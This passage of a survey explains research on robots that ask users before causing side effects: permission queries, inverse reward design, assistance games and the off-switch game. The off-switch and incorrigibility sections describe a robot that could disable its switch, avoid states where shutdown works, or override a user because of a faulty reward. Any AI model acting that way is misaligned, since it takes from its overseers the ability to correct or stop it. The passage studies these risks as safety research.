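| Carpet and d2 | Only b1 and d2 are free | 9 | 6 | 3 |
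| Carpet and b1 | Only b1 and d2 are free | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Carpet and b2 | Only b1 and d2 are free | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| b1 and d2 | Only the carpet is free | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| b2 and d2 | Only the carpet is free | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| b1 and b2 | Only the carpet is free | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and d2. Permission to move a box is useful only if the robot also has permission to open the door behind it, but permission to open the door is useful by itself.

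The number of possible questions grows quickly, so the full algorithm, MMRQ-*k*, avoids checking them all. It starts with one question, finds the route that makes that question look worst, and adds the features on that route to a pool. It then considers only questions built from the pool, and stops when the pool no longer grows. Suppose the robot would cross carpet 1 if it could, carpet 2 if carpet 1 were locked, and so on down a long list. The best two-carpet question is about the first two, and the algorithm finds it after adding only the third carpet to its pool. The algorithm also skips any question that can do no better than one it has already checked against the same worst case.

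A simpler, greedy method builds a question by adding whichever features look most valuable at each step. Zhang and colleagues' slides contain an example with three carpets in which the greedy question has a maximum regret of 10 and the best question has a maximum regret of 1. One layout that produces these figures has two stretches. On the first, the robot can cross carpet 1 with no penalty, cross carpet 3 with a penalty of 10, or avoid both with a penalty of 20. On the second, it can cross carpet 2 with no penalty or avoid it with a penalty of 1. Under the greedy method, the robot asks about carpets 1 and 2, which lie on the best route. If it may not cross carpet 1, it incurs the penalty of 20, although it might have been allowed to cross carpet 3. If it asks about carpets 1 and 3 instead, it risks only the penalty of 1 for avoiding carpet 2.

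### Earlier work on choosing questions

The decision theorist Leonard Savage suggested the minimax regret criterion without endorsing it. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) applied it to rewards that a user has only partly specified. The paper contrasts it with planning for the lowest possible reward, which tends to be overcautious because it penalises a policy for outcomes that no other policy could have improved. Minimax regret penalises a policy only for what a better policy would have gained under the same reward. In the carpet example, the carpet route could fall short of the best choice by as much as 44 and the detour by only 6, so a robot that can't ask takes the detour.

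In Regan and Boutilier's method, the reward for each action in each state starts with a lower and an upper bound. The robot then asks the user whether a particular reward is at least the midpoint of its bounds, and either answer halves the gap. It asks about rewards that have wide gaps and often affect its current plan or the strongest alternative.

In random test problems with 50 unknown rewards, the robot found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, even though 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. Uncertainty here is the total of the gaps between each reward's highest and lowest possible values. A robot that always halved the widest gap cut the uncertainty to 15.6% but reduced its regret more slowly. Evidently, a robot doesn't need to learn most of what its user wants, only the part that affects its plan. In a test about sharing computing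 resources between two servers, the robot asked about only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action, compared with 68% when it chose questions by planning for the lowest possible reward.

No people answered these questions, and people might find them hard. Few users could say whether a dirty carpet is worth at least −25. Regan and Boutilier point out that the robot could rephrase such a question as a choice between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble, so the user wouldn't have to name a number.

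In *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2017), the robot starts with a list of candidate rewards and a probability for each, then asks which of *k* plans the user likes best. It selects the plans to resolve the uncertainty that most affects its own decision. In a simulated driving task, for example, the candidates include drivers who avoid other cars and drivers who like to hit them. A good question offers one trajectory that hits a car and one that doesn't. A rival method that looked for trajectories as different as possible offered two that avoided cars, one on the left and one on the right, so the user's choice wouldn't show whether they wanted to hit cars or avoid them.

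Zhang and colleagues prove that a robot loses nothing by limiting itself to questions about whole policies. They build each question by adding one policy at a time, which guarantees at least 1 − ((*k* − 1)/*k*)^*k* of the best possible expected value, where *k* is the number of options the user is given. With two options, that is 75%. Most people would find a whole policy too complicated to judge, so the robot then looks for short trajectories that give it nearly the same information. In simulations, this worked best when the user had few options to compare.

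However, after the user answers, the 2017 robot still follows the policy with the highest expected reward. If its list of candidates or its probabilities are wrong, that policy may do damage the user never agreed to. Under the permission rule that Zhang and colleagues introduced a year later, the robot removes this risk by asking the user about the changes themselves.

### The 2018 test

Zhang and colleagues tested MMRQ-*k* on a simulated 6-by-6 grid. The robot started in the bottom left corner and had to turn off a switch in the top right, moving north, east or northeast. Ten clean carpets lay in random cells, and the robot wasn't told which it was allowed to dirty. It received no penalty for crossing a carpet and a random penalty between 0 and 1 for each bare cell, so crossing carpets generally lowered its total penalty. The left column and top row never had carpets, which guaranteed one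 safe route. The robot could ask one question before moving. The researchers ran 1,500 trials with different layouts.

They compared MMRQ-*k* with exhaustive search, the greedy method, choosing relevant carpets at random, choosing any carpets at random, and asking no question. They scored each question by its maximum regret, rescaled so that the best possible question scored 0 and a useless one scored 1.

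MMRQ-*k* always matched the exhaustive search and was much faster for longer questions. For questions about one or two carpets, the greedy method often did just as well. When the robot could ask about nearly all the carpets, every method did well because few different questions were possible. The greedy method fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. There were then 210 possible questions, and the greedy method was more likely to choose a poor one.

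The test measured how good the questions were, assuming that the user answered them correctly. It didn't measure whether people understood the questions or how they felt about being interrupted. All the methods, including the random ones, were safe because the same linear program chose the final route.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated a user who allowed each carpet with a fixed probability, and compared average regret instead of maximum regret. MMRQ-*k* still beat the greedy method unless that probability was close to 0 or 1. If users refuse almost everything, no question helps much, and if they allow almost everything, the greedy method's optimistic assumptions are usually correct.

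### When no safe route is known

The 2018 robot asks questions to improve on a route already known to be safe, but many buildings have no such route. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues addressed this problem with a robot that asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe route or proves that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the user. They also add a constraint to the linear program requiring the robot to reach its goal, because otherwise it could satisfy the permission rule by standing still.

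The robot now tries to ask as few questions as possible on average, so it needs a probability that each unknown feature is free. Finding the best order of questions is impractical when there are many features, so Zhang and colleagues track two lists to look for a good next question.

One list contains the set of unknown features that each dominating policy changes. A policy is ruled out if it changes even one locked feature, so no safe policy exists once every set contains a locked feature.

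The other list contains the smallest sets of features that would block every route if they were all locked. Zhang and colleagues call these irreducible infeasible sets, a term from linear programming. Once every blocking set contains a free feature, at least one route must be open. Each list poses a *set-cover problem*, which is to find the fewest elements that include at least one from every set. But the robot can only ask about a feature, and the user's answer determines which list that feature helps to cover.

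The example has four unknown features, which we can call a door, a carpet, a box and a vase. The upper route changes the door and the carpet, and the lower route changes the door and the box. Neither route touches the vase, so it is irrelevant.

| List | Sets | What the robot learns when it has covered them all |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | {door, carpet} and {door, box} | With a locked feature in each set, no safe route exists |
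| Blocking sets | {door} and {carpet, box} | With a free feature in each set, a safe route exists |

The door is free with probability 0.5, and the carpet and the box are each free with probability 0.6. The best plan is to ask about the door first. Half the time it is locked, and the robot is finished after one question. Otherwise, it asks about the carpet and finishes after two questions if the carpet is free, or goes on to the box and finishes after three. The average is

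0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7 questions

A more obvious approach is to pick the route most likely to be safe and ask about its most promising feature. Zhang and colleagues call this the most-likely-policy heuristic. It starts with the carpet. If the carpet is free, the robot still has to ask about the door, which makes two questions. If the carpet is locked, it asks about the box. A locked box settles the matter after two questions, and a free box means a third question, about the door. The average is

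0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2) = 2.24 questions

This approach puts off asking about the door because it is less likely to be free than the carpet or the box, even though both routes depend on it. The set-cover method scores each feature using both possible answers. It multiplies the probability that the feature is free by the share of blocking sets that contain it, then adds the probability that the feature is locked times the share of routes that use it. The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. The carpet and the box each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot asks about the door first, which is the best order.

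The score can lead the robot to ask more questions than necessary when one outcome is much more likely than the other. Suppose the door is free with probability 0.9 and the carpet and box with probability 0.1 each. Using the score, the robot still asks about the door first and needs 2.71 questions on average. There is probably no safe route, and the robot could prove this faster by asking about the carpet and then the box, which takes 2.09 questions on average. Zhang and colleagues' second heuristic avoids this problem by estimating how many questions will remain after each possible answer, weighted by how likely a safe route is to exist.

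Both heuristics were tested on 6 by 6 grids with random walls and 10, 12 or 14 carpets, with 200 trials for each number of carpets. The probability that each carpet was free was also set at random. Both heuristics asked nearly as few questions as the best possible order, around three or fewer on average, and fewer than the simpler methods. With 14 carpets, computing the best order took about 41 seconds per question, and the heuristics were far faster. The second heuristic came closer to the best order but took slightly more computing time.

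Some simpler methods did well when nearly all the carpets were likely to be free, or nearly all locked, but they could do much worse in other conditions. The second heuristic also came closest to the ideal on a 10 by 10 grid with 40 carpets, where the robot had only five seconds to build its lists and used whatever it had found by then.

### What the probabilities can and cannot affect

A robot that relies on inference needs accurate probabilities to behave safely. If the 0.008 in the carpet example should be 0.3, the robot crosses a carpet it should have avoided. The 2020 robot uses its probabilities only to choose what to ask next. Wrong probabilities may lead it to ask about the carpet before the door and waste the user's time, but they aren't part of the linear program that plans its route.

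Zhang and colleagues also argue that shortcuts in choosing questions can't make the robot unsafe. On large problems, the robot may have to skip some dominating policies or group similar features together, and it may then choose poor questions. But they say its safety depends on how it finds the route it follows. If the robot already has a safe route, a poor question helps it less. If it doesn't, it will at worst ask about every unknown feature and then find a safe route if there is one.

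A slip in the 2020 paper illustrates this. Zhang and colleagues' printed formula for computing the blocking sets keeps only sets that share exactly one feature with every route, which is narrower than their definition. If three routes change features a and b, b and c, and a and c, the formula yields no blocking sets. A robot that relied on it would conclude, before asking anything, that a safe route exists. It would then solve the linear program, find no permitted route, and fail at its task without breaking anything.

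The reply covers only the choice of questions. In a complicated environment, the linear program itself can become too large to solve exactly. A robot might then need to approximate the solution, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that approximate planning methods may not guarantee safety.

Designers of software agents can use the same separation. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers, notes that the code that enforces permissions is a small part of an agent, so verifying that code could make the whole agent safer even if its other parts are unreliable. None of the surveyed systems verifies this code.

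### Conditions on the guarantee

The guarantee that the robot never changes a locked feature holds only if its model of the world is correct. For example, the model must already include the fact that driving over the carpet leaves a mark. The tests used movements whose results were certain, but real wheels slip. If every route carries a small chance of sliding onto the carpet, a rule that forbids any chance of dirtying the carpet excludes every route. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting an upper limit on visits to dirty-carpet states instead. Someone would then have to decide how much risk of an accident to tolerate.

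The robot also needs a complete list of features, because the permission rule protects only what is listed. If nobody listed the carpet's cleanliness, the linear program has no constraint on it, and the robot will dirty the carpet without breaking the rule. This is a serious gap, since people leave things out of objectives partly because they never thought of them, and the same people may write the feature list. Another objection, raised in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, is that the list adds to the designer's work. Inference can sometimes handle missing features better, as when the IRD robot in Lavaland avoided lava without having a feature for it.

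The user has to understand the list too. "May I dirty the carpet?" is easy to answer, but many robots describe the world with numbers that mean nothing to their users. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) say that finding descriptions people can use to answer a robot's questions is largely an open problem.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that permissions are independent, which means in part that an answer about one feature reveals nothing about the others. If this is false, the only consequence is that the robot asks more questions than it needs to. For example, a user who allows one box to be moved may well allow them all to be moved. They suggest grouping such features when the connection is certain.

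The approach also assumes that a permission doesn't depend on what else the robot changes. But a user might let the robot leave either the inside door or the front door open, but not both, because then the cat gets out. A robot that asks about each door separately will get permission for each and could leave both open. Zhang and colleagues recognise that permissions can depend on one another, and propose richer features. For example, a door could be *revertible*, meaning the robot may open it but must close it before finishing. The robot can also stay safe by treating a door as revertible even when the user would sometimes let it stay open. Richer features make the list of possible questions longer, since asking whether a door may be opened differs from asking whether it may be left open. In the worst case, the robot has to consider every combination of the features' values.

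Finally, the method depends on users answering correctly. If a user mistakenly says yes, a locked feature is treated as free, and no later step will catch the error. People may also grant more than they intend when they set permissions in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three ways of controlling software agents. Agents took more actions outside their assigned task when users wrote general rules (allow, ask or never) than when users approved each action or a model reviewed them automatically.

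### When the robot cannot avoid a side effect

Because permissions in this system are absolute, the 2020 robot gives up if every route changes something locked, even if the harm is slight and the task is urgent. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider the method unsuitable where users expect a robot to finish its task with as little damage as possible. They give the example of a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians when it drives through puddles. If every road to the destination has puddles, a passenger would probably rather the car slowed down than refused to go.

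*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) replaces permissions with penalties of different sizes. For example, breaking a vase on a carpet counts as mild, and breaking one on a hard floor as severe. The robot chooses where and how to ask. It can request a yes or no, a correction, a ranking of two actions or a demonstration, and it considers how much each would teach it, how much effort it would take the user, and how likely the user is to reply. It then balances avoiding the learned penalties against completing its task.

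This lets Anand and Saisubramanian's robot choose the lesser harm, but the robot starts by assuming that none of its actions has a bad side effect, and learns otherwise from feedback. If it has never asked about an action or a similar one, it continues to treat that action as acceptable, whereas the permission rule would forbid it. Anand and Saisubramanian also assume that any feedback the user gives is accurate and immediate, so their method relies on the user's answers as much as Zhang and colleagues' does.

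### Keeping the number of questions low

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the robot needed to ask few questions because only a few features affected its route. In a Cambridge seminar, *Approaches to avoiding negative side effects*, Garriga Alonso (2018) doubted that the human feedback would scale well to larger problems and noted that the method applies only when the world divides into distinct states and features. A home contains thousands of objects, and a robot could find a new relevant feature in each room where it works.

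Asking about states instead of features doesn't remove the problem. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) describes a robot that uses a linear program to find the states that block a plan, then asks whether it needs to avoid or visit them. In the worst case, it asks about every state.

A theoretical result suggests that some burden of this kind is unavoidable unless the robot starts with useful knowledge. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help* (2024) considers an agent that can ask a mentor what to do in a world where some mistakes are irreparable. In general, such an agent either keeps asking constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. It can ask less and less often only under further assumptions, chiefly that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. Zhang and colleagues' robot has a different advantage. It knows the consequences of its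 actions before it moves, so the user only needs to say which consequences are allowed.

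## The case for combining inference with questions

A robot can use the specified objective to decide what to ask. In the carpet example, if the test house had no carpet, the missing penalty leaves the probability that the user minds at 0.3. Asking first is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 7.2 on average, compared with 4 for the detour. If the test house had a carpet on the short route, crossing at once is worth more than asking. A robot that interprets the objective first can therefore ask only in the first case.

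Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up queries to become a key use of IRD's posterior. The robot can use the posterior to choose what to ask about, since it is widest for the weights that the training maps left undetermined.

### Choosing between reward functions

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns this idea into an algorithm. In its example, Alice is designing a program that books flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first objective penalises only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for stops, the program picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. Nothing in testing reminds her to penalise overnight flights, so the program later books one.

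Plain IRD can learn from her final objective only that the $7 flight was the best one on offer, not how she would rank the others. Active IRD learns more about that ranking by having her compare two objectives that both ignore stops. One would book a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but she prefers the second, so the program infers that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight.

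The algorithm works as follows:

1. The robot draws a pool of possible objectives (100 in most of the tests) and works out how it would behave under each one in the training environment.
2. It builds a short list from the pool, adding one objective at a time. Each time, it adds the one that makes the designer's choice most informative about the true reward.
3. The designer picks the objective on the list that would produce the best behaviour.
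4. The robot updates its posterior with IRD's formula. The normalising constant is now cheap to compute, because the designer had only a few options.
5. The robot returns to step 2 with the new posterior.

To measure how informative a choice would be, the robot calculates

information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | true reward)

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. It equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the answer. The second is high when even someone who knew the true reward couldn't predict it, which means the answer is mostly noise.

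The carpet example shows why the second term matters. Suppose the robot asks the user to choose between the objective that omits the carpet and the one that penalises dirt. In a test house without a carpet, both objectives produce the same behaviour, so the user is equally likely to choose either one, whatever they want. Both terms are 1 bit, so the answer provides no information. In a test house with a carpet on the short route, the first term is still about 0.99 bits, but the second falls to about 0.68. The answer then provides about 0.31 bits of information, out of the robot's initial 0.88 bits of uncertainty.

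Whole objectives can be hard to compare when they differ in many ways. Mindermann and colleagues therefore also tried *feature queries*, in which the robot fixes most of the weights and the designer sets one or a few of the others, perhaps with a slider.

The researchers tested the method in two simulations. In one, the robot chose among 100 flights, each described by 20 features. In the other, it moved around a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects, some to approach and others to avoid. The robot asked 20 questions about one training environment, and the researchers measured its regret in 100 new ones. Even with randomly chosen questions, short lists led to lower regret than plain IRD after as few as five questions. Longer lists did better on the first question, because a choice from many objectives gives more information about the best behaviour, but repeating plain IRD taught the robot little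 about how the designer would rank the alternatives. Selecting questions for how informative they were did substantially better than either random questions or plain IRD.

These tests used a simulated designer. Its answers followed the same formula that the robot used to interpret them, with the same β, so the robot's user model was exactly right. The tests therefore show that the questions are efficient if people answer as the model assumes, but not whether people can answer them well.

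### Showing the designer where the objective fails

Active IRD cannot learn about a feature that is absent from the training environment, as Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot instead proposes new environments, choosing each one where it expects the designer's next objective to be most informative about the true reward. The designer sees how the robot would behave there and revises the objective.

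In the carpet example, the robot could simulate a house with a carpet on the short route. If the user watches it cross and leaves the objective alone, the probability that the user minds falls to 0.008. If the user adds a penalty, the probability rises to about 0.54 and the robot takes the detour. It doesn't rise further because the detour is only 6 worse for a user who doesn't mind, so under the model, with a β of 0.1, about a third of such users would add the penalty anyway.

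He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane highway, among two other cars and two traffic cones. There were about 274,000 possible layouts during development, too many for a designer to check. They compared their method with choosing layouts at random and with choosing the most difficult ones, where the cars and cones were closest. With simulated designers, their method led to significantly lower regret than either alternative. They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to revise objectives over four rounds. The experts' objectives led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, when the method had chosen the layouts.

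Some of the most useful layouts didn't look difficult. On one road with only two other cars, the current objective made the car crash. In other layouts the car narrowly missed another vehicle, which the experts rated as bad driving even though it broke none of the study's seven rules. A designer can recognise such behaviour without having thought to forbid it, so this kind of question helps catch what the designer forgot to specify. The designer can also add a missing feature, and the robot then reinterprets the earlier objectives with that feature included.

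However, the robot can only propose what its simulator contains. If nobody put carpets in the simulated houses, no proposal will show the user how the robot crosses one. He and Dragan's method is also not guaranteed to find every failure, and each proposal took about four minutes to compute.

### Demonstrations first, then questions

In *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) start with demonstrations and then ask the user to choose between pairs of trajectories. They argue that this order is at least as informative as the reverse, because a demonstration contains the same information whenever the robot receives it, but a robot that already has it can ask better questions. They extend the argument to any information the robot receives passively, which would include a written objective.

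In simulations, the robot learned as much from one demonstration and 10 questions as from 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft-landing task and 20 in a robot-arm task.

In the arm task, the robot did worse with three demonstrations than with one, though still better than with none. Good demonstrations were hard to give in that task, and several poor ones made the robot more confident in the wrong reward. A carelessly written objective could do the same, and the robot would then have to ask extra questions to correct its initial estimate.

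Bıyık and colleagues also ran a study in which 15 people trained a physical Fetch robot arm. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. Participants judged the robot better at the task when its training combined a demonstration with questions, and they preferred that method. With demonstrations alone, the robot sometimes learned to avoid an obstacle so strongly that it never reached for its goal. But participants didn't find answering questions easier than giving more demonstrations, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

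The questions in that study came from an older method, which picks questions whose answers the robot can't predict. A choice between two identical trajectories is ideal by that standard. In further studies, Bıyık and colleagues instead chose questions using the same information measure as Active IRD, and participants found them significantly easier to answer. This is some evidence from real people that questions chosen for what the robot will learn can also be easier to answer.

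### Assistance games

These methods mostly separate learning from acting, so the robot finishes its questions before it starts work. An *assistance game* combines the two. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a user and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the user knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior over possible reward functions and updates it as it watches the user. Teaching and learning both raise the shared reward, so neither the user nor the robot needs a separate reward for them.

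In one example, a user and a robot make office supplies. The user first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the user and a staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that saw this would conclude that the user prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the user makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot can infer that the user values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The user gives up 0.04 on the first two items but gains 3.2 from what the robot makes.

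The robot draws the right conclusion only if it expects the user to be teaching. Similarly, a user who knows that the robot will interpret a written objective may write it differently from one who expects the robot to follow it literally, so the robot needs to know which kind of user it has.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a decision problem in which part of the state, here the user's reward function, is hidden. To act optimally, the robot needs to track only the state of the world and its current belief about that function. The robot then treats a question like any other action, asking it when the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

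Shah, Freire and colleagues describe what a robot gains from combining inference with questions in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). In one example, a robot has to bake a pie while the user is at work and can't say which filling to use. A robot that must learn the whole reward before acting would wait. An assistive robot makes the crust, which every pie needs, and asks about the filling when the user gets home. In another example, the robot doesn't know how the user wants it to dispose of wormy apples, and it asks only if it finds one.

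This avoids some questions that Zhang and colleagues' algorithms would ask. Their robot drops questions about features that could never affect its route. An assistive robot can also put off a question that might matter but probably won't. For example, it could set out for the switch and ask about the carpet only if it finds the other way blocked. But waiting is risky because the user may be unreachable by then, and some early steps can't be undone. A robot that plans over the whole game accounts for both risks, provided its model of the user's availability is right.

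### Solving larger games

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2020), agents trained alongside a partner that knew the task learned to seek information and answer questions. But good policies for assistance games are hard to find, and earlier researchers had mostly studied small worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game based on Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals, where the user knows which house to build and the assistant has to work it out while helping.

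A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. It first learned that placing or breaking a block is usually a mistake when the plan is unknown, so it ended up doing almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated predicting from acting. Their system trains a neural network to predict the finished house and the user's next action, then uses those predictions to search through possible sequences of moves.

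With a simulated user, the assistant built about 27% of each house, and the user's own actions fell from 200 to 158. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the user broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

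The assistant could move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing, so it had no way to ask a question. The experiment shows that a robot can infer a complicated goal from a person's actions and corrections while it works, but not that it would choose good questions. For future work, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models on whole conversations as assistance games, which would give the models an incentive to ask clarifying questions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the same pair play repeatedly.

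### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about the reward can also give a robot a reason to let its user stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot with a plan worth *U* to the user. The user knows *U*, but the robot doesn't. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the user to allow it or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0 to the user.

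A rational user allows the plan only if it is worth at least as much as switching the robot off. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is then the smaller of two amounts:

Δ = min{E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0)}

If the robot switches itself off, it misses the benefit of a good plan, and if it goes ahead, it does harm when the plan is bad. Neither loss can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

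Suppose the robot plans to cross the carpet and has no way around it. The last column of the table gives the error rate, in either direction, at which waiting for the user stops being worthwhile.

| Probability that the user minds | Worth of crossing at once | Worth of waiting for a rational user | Gain from waiting | User error rate that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −5 | 7 | 7 | 37% |
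| 0.05 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 2 | 17% |
| 0.008 | 9.6 | 9.92 | 0.32 | 3% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

In the first row, the robot's best alternative is to switch itself off, so the gain is 7 − 0.

The table also illustrates the main objection to relying on uncertainty. Successful inference makes the robot more confident, so it has less to gain from deferring. When the robot learns that the test house had a carpet, the user error rate it will tolerate drops from 37% to 3%. A completely certain robot defers only to a user who never makes mistakes. Waiting also carries no penalty in this model. If it carried the same penalty of 1 as a question, the robot would not wait at a probability of 0.008 even for a perfect user.

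Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that a confident robot is sometimes right not to defer. They give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also point out that their robot can't learn what the user wants except by deferring. If it had another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information elsewhere and then decide for itself. Later papers rework the game more formally. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats it as a game of incomplete information, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) starts from the same concern about robots that are too certain of what an irrational user wants.

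### Robots that are confident and wrong

Deferring less is harmless if the robot's confidence is justified. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when it isn't. In its example, a risky action is worth 2 to the user in half of cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe action is always worth 1. Only the user knows which case applies. The robot's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that values the risky action at 54 instead of −50.

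The faulty robot ranks the risky action above the safe one in both cases, so it takes that action whatever the user says. The user loses 50 in 5% of all games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the user can gain from any game. Adding an off switch makes no difference if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the robot still expects the risky action to be worth more than switching off. Better information about the user doesn't help either, because the error is in how the robot uses that information.

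Carey notes that a wrong prior can have the same effect. If a robot starts out certain that its user doesn't mind dirt, no answer will change that certainty under Bayes' rule. IRD could make the robot nearly as certain if the user was out of the room when it crossed the test carpet, and the robot might then dismiss a later objection as a probable mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommended that designers represent the robot's uncertainty accurately. A robot that is less certain than the evidence justifies would defer more but be less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Carey replies that people need an off switch precisely when the designers have made a mistake. To rely on the earlier theorems, designers would need a prior, a reward function and a set of approximations with no errors that matter.

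Carey would rather have obedience depend on something simpler, such as one small module that engineers can verify. In the example, a robot hard-coded to shut down on command gives the user an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot avoids the state in which the switch works if it can. Rewarding the robot for shutting down creates other problems. If the reward is large, the robot shuts down even when its reward function is correct. If the reward only equals what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, it still avoids the switch whenever doing so brings even a slight benefit.

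Another proposal, *policy-mixing*, has the robot follow orders for a set number of steps and then check how well its model predicts them. This check could reveal a bad model. Carey worries that a system that handles only some kinds of error will still resist correction for the others.

Inference could also be combined with Zhang and colleagues' permission rule. The robot could use IRD to decide which questions to ask first, and the rule would still keep it from acting without an answer. The rule would be harder to get around than Carey's switch, because it applies however the robot reaches a forbidden state. But the robot would have to ask even at a probability of 0.008, so the user would lose much of the time that inference was supposed to save.

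### IRD and permission queries on the same task

None of these experiments compares IRD directly with permission queries. The researchers tested each approach against simpler versions of itself or, in Lavaland, against a robot that followed its objective literally.

The existing test worlds would probably favour different robots. In the harder Lavaland conditions, a permission robot would have no lava feature to ask about and could drive into the lava. On Zhang and colleagues' grid of carpets, a cautious IRD robot trained without carpets would stay on the bare floor and never learn which carpets the user would have let it cross. A fair comparison would need to include some hazards that are on the robot's list of features and some that aren't, and to count questions as well as damage.

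## Do people specify goals the way inference assumes?

If a robot assumes that its user tested the objective in a house with a carpet on the short route, it calculates a 0.008 probability that the user minds dirt, and it crosses the carpet. If the user never considered carpets, the probability should be 0.3, and the robot has chosen a route worth −5 on average over a detour worth 4. The robot can make this mistake even if its arithmetic is correct, because it made a wrong assumption about the person who wrote the objective.

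Inverse reward design (IRD) makes four main assumptions about that person:

- The designer chose an objective that works nearly as well as possible in a test environment that the robot knows.
- The designer knew how the robot would behave under each objective.
- The designer's mistakes are random, and the more harm a mistake would do, the less likely the designer is to make it.
- The robot's candidate rewards include the true one, or something close to it.

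Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raised doubts about the last two. They called their model of mistakes relatively simple and planned to test better ones on people. Other researchers have since studied how people write rewards, mostly for *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error.

### Where the designer tested the objective

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent for Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants set the reward for each of the four combinations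 of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have been enough, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of participants wrote something more complicated. The optimal policy produced the right behaviour for 25 of the 30 rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues count this as support for IRD. If a reward works in some layouts and fails in others, it is better to treat it as evidence of what the designer wants than as a definition of it. But the robot would also have to know which layouts the designer had checked. Participants were asked to write a reward for all 12 layouts, but the software picked the layout each time they trained an agent. If all layouts were equally likely, someone who trained only the required three agents had about a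 30% chance of never seeing food and water in opposite corners. A robot that used the task description as its record of the test environment would wrongly infer that this person had checked all 12 layouts.

Real projects seldom leave a better record. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined 10 papers on self-driving, and only one fully described its reward function and the related settings. Eight of the research teams explained how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This partly helps IRD, because a designer who keeps revising until the behaviour looks right has at least checked it in some environment, but the robot still needs to find out which one.

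The environments that people find easy tend to be the least informative. Ratner and colleagues counted how many different rewards would produce the desired route on a given map. In a follow-up study with 80 people, participants who wrote a separate reward for each map worked faster when many rewards worked, but regret in new environments was lower when few did. A test house without a carpet is easy because many rewards would produce the desired route there.

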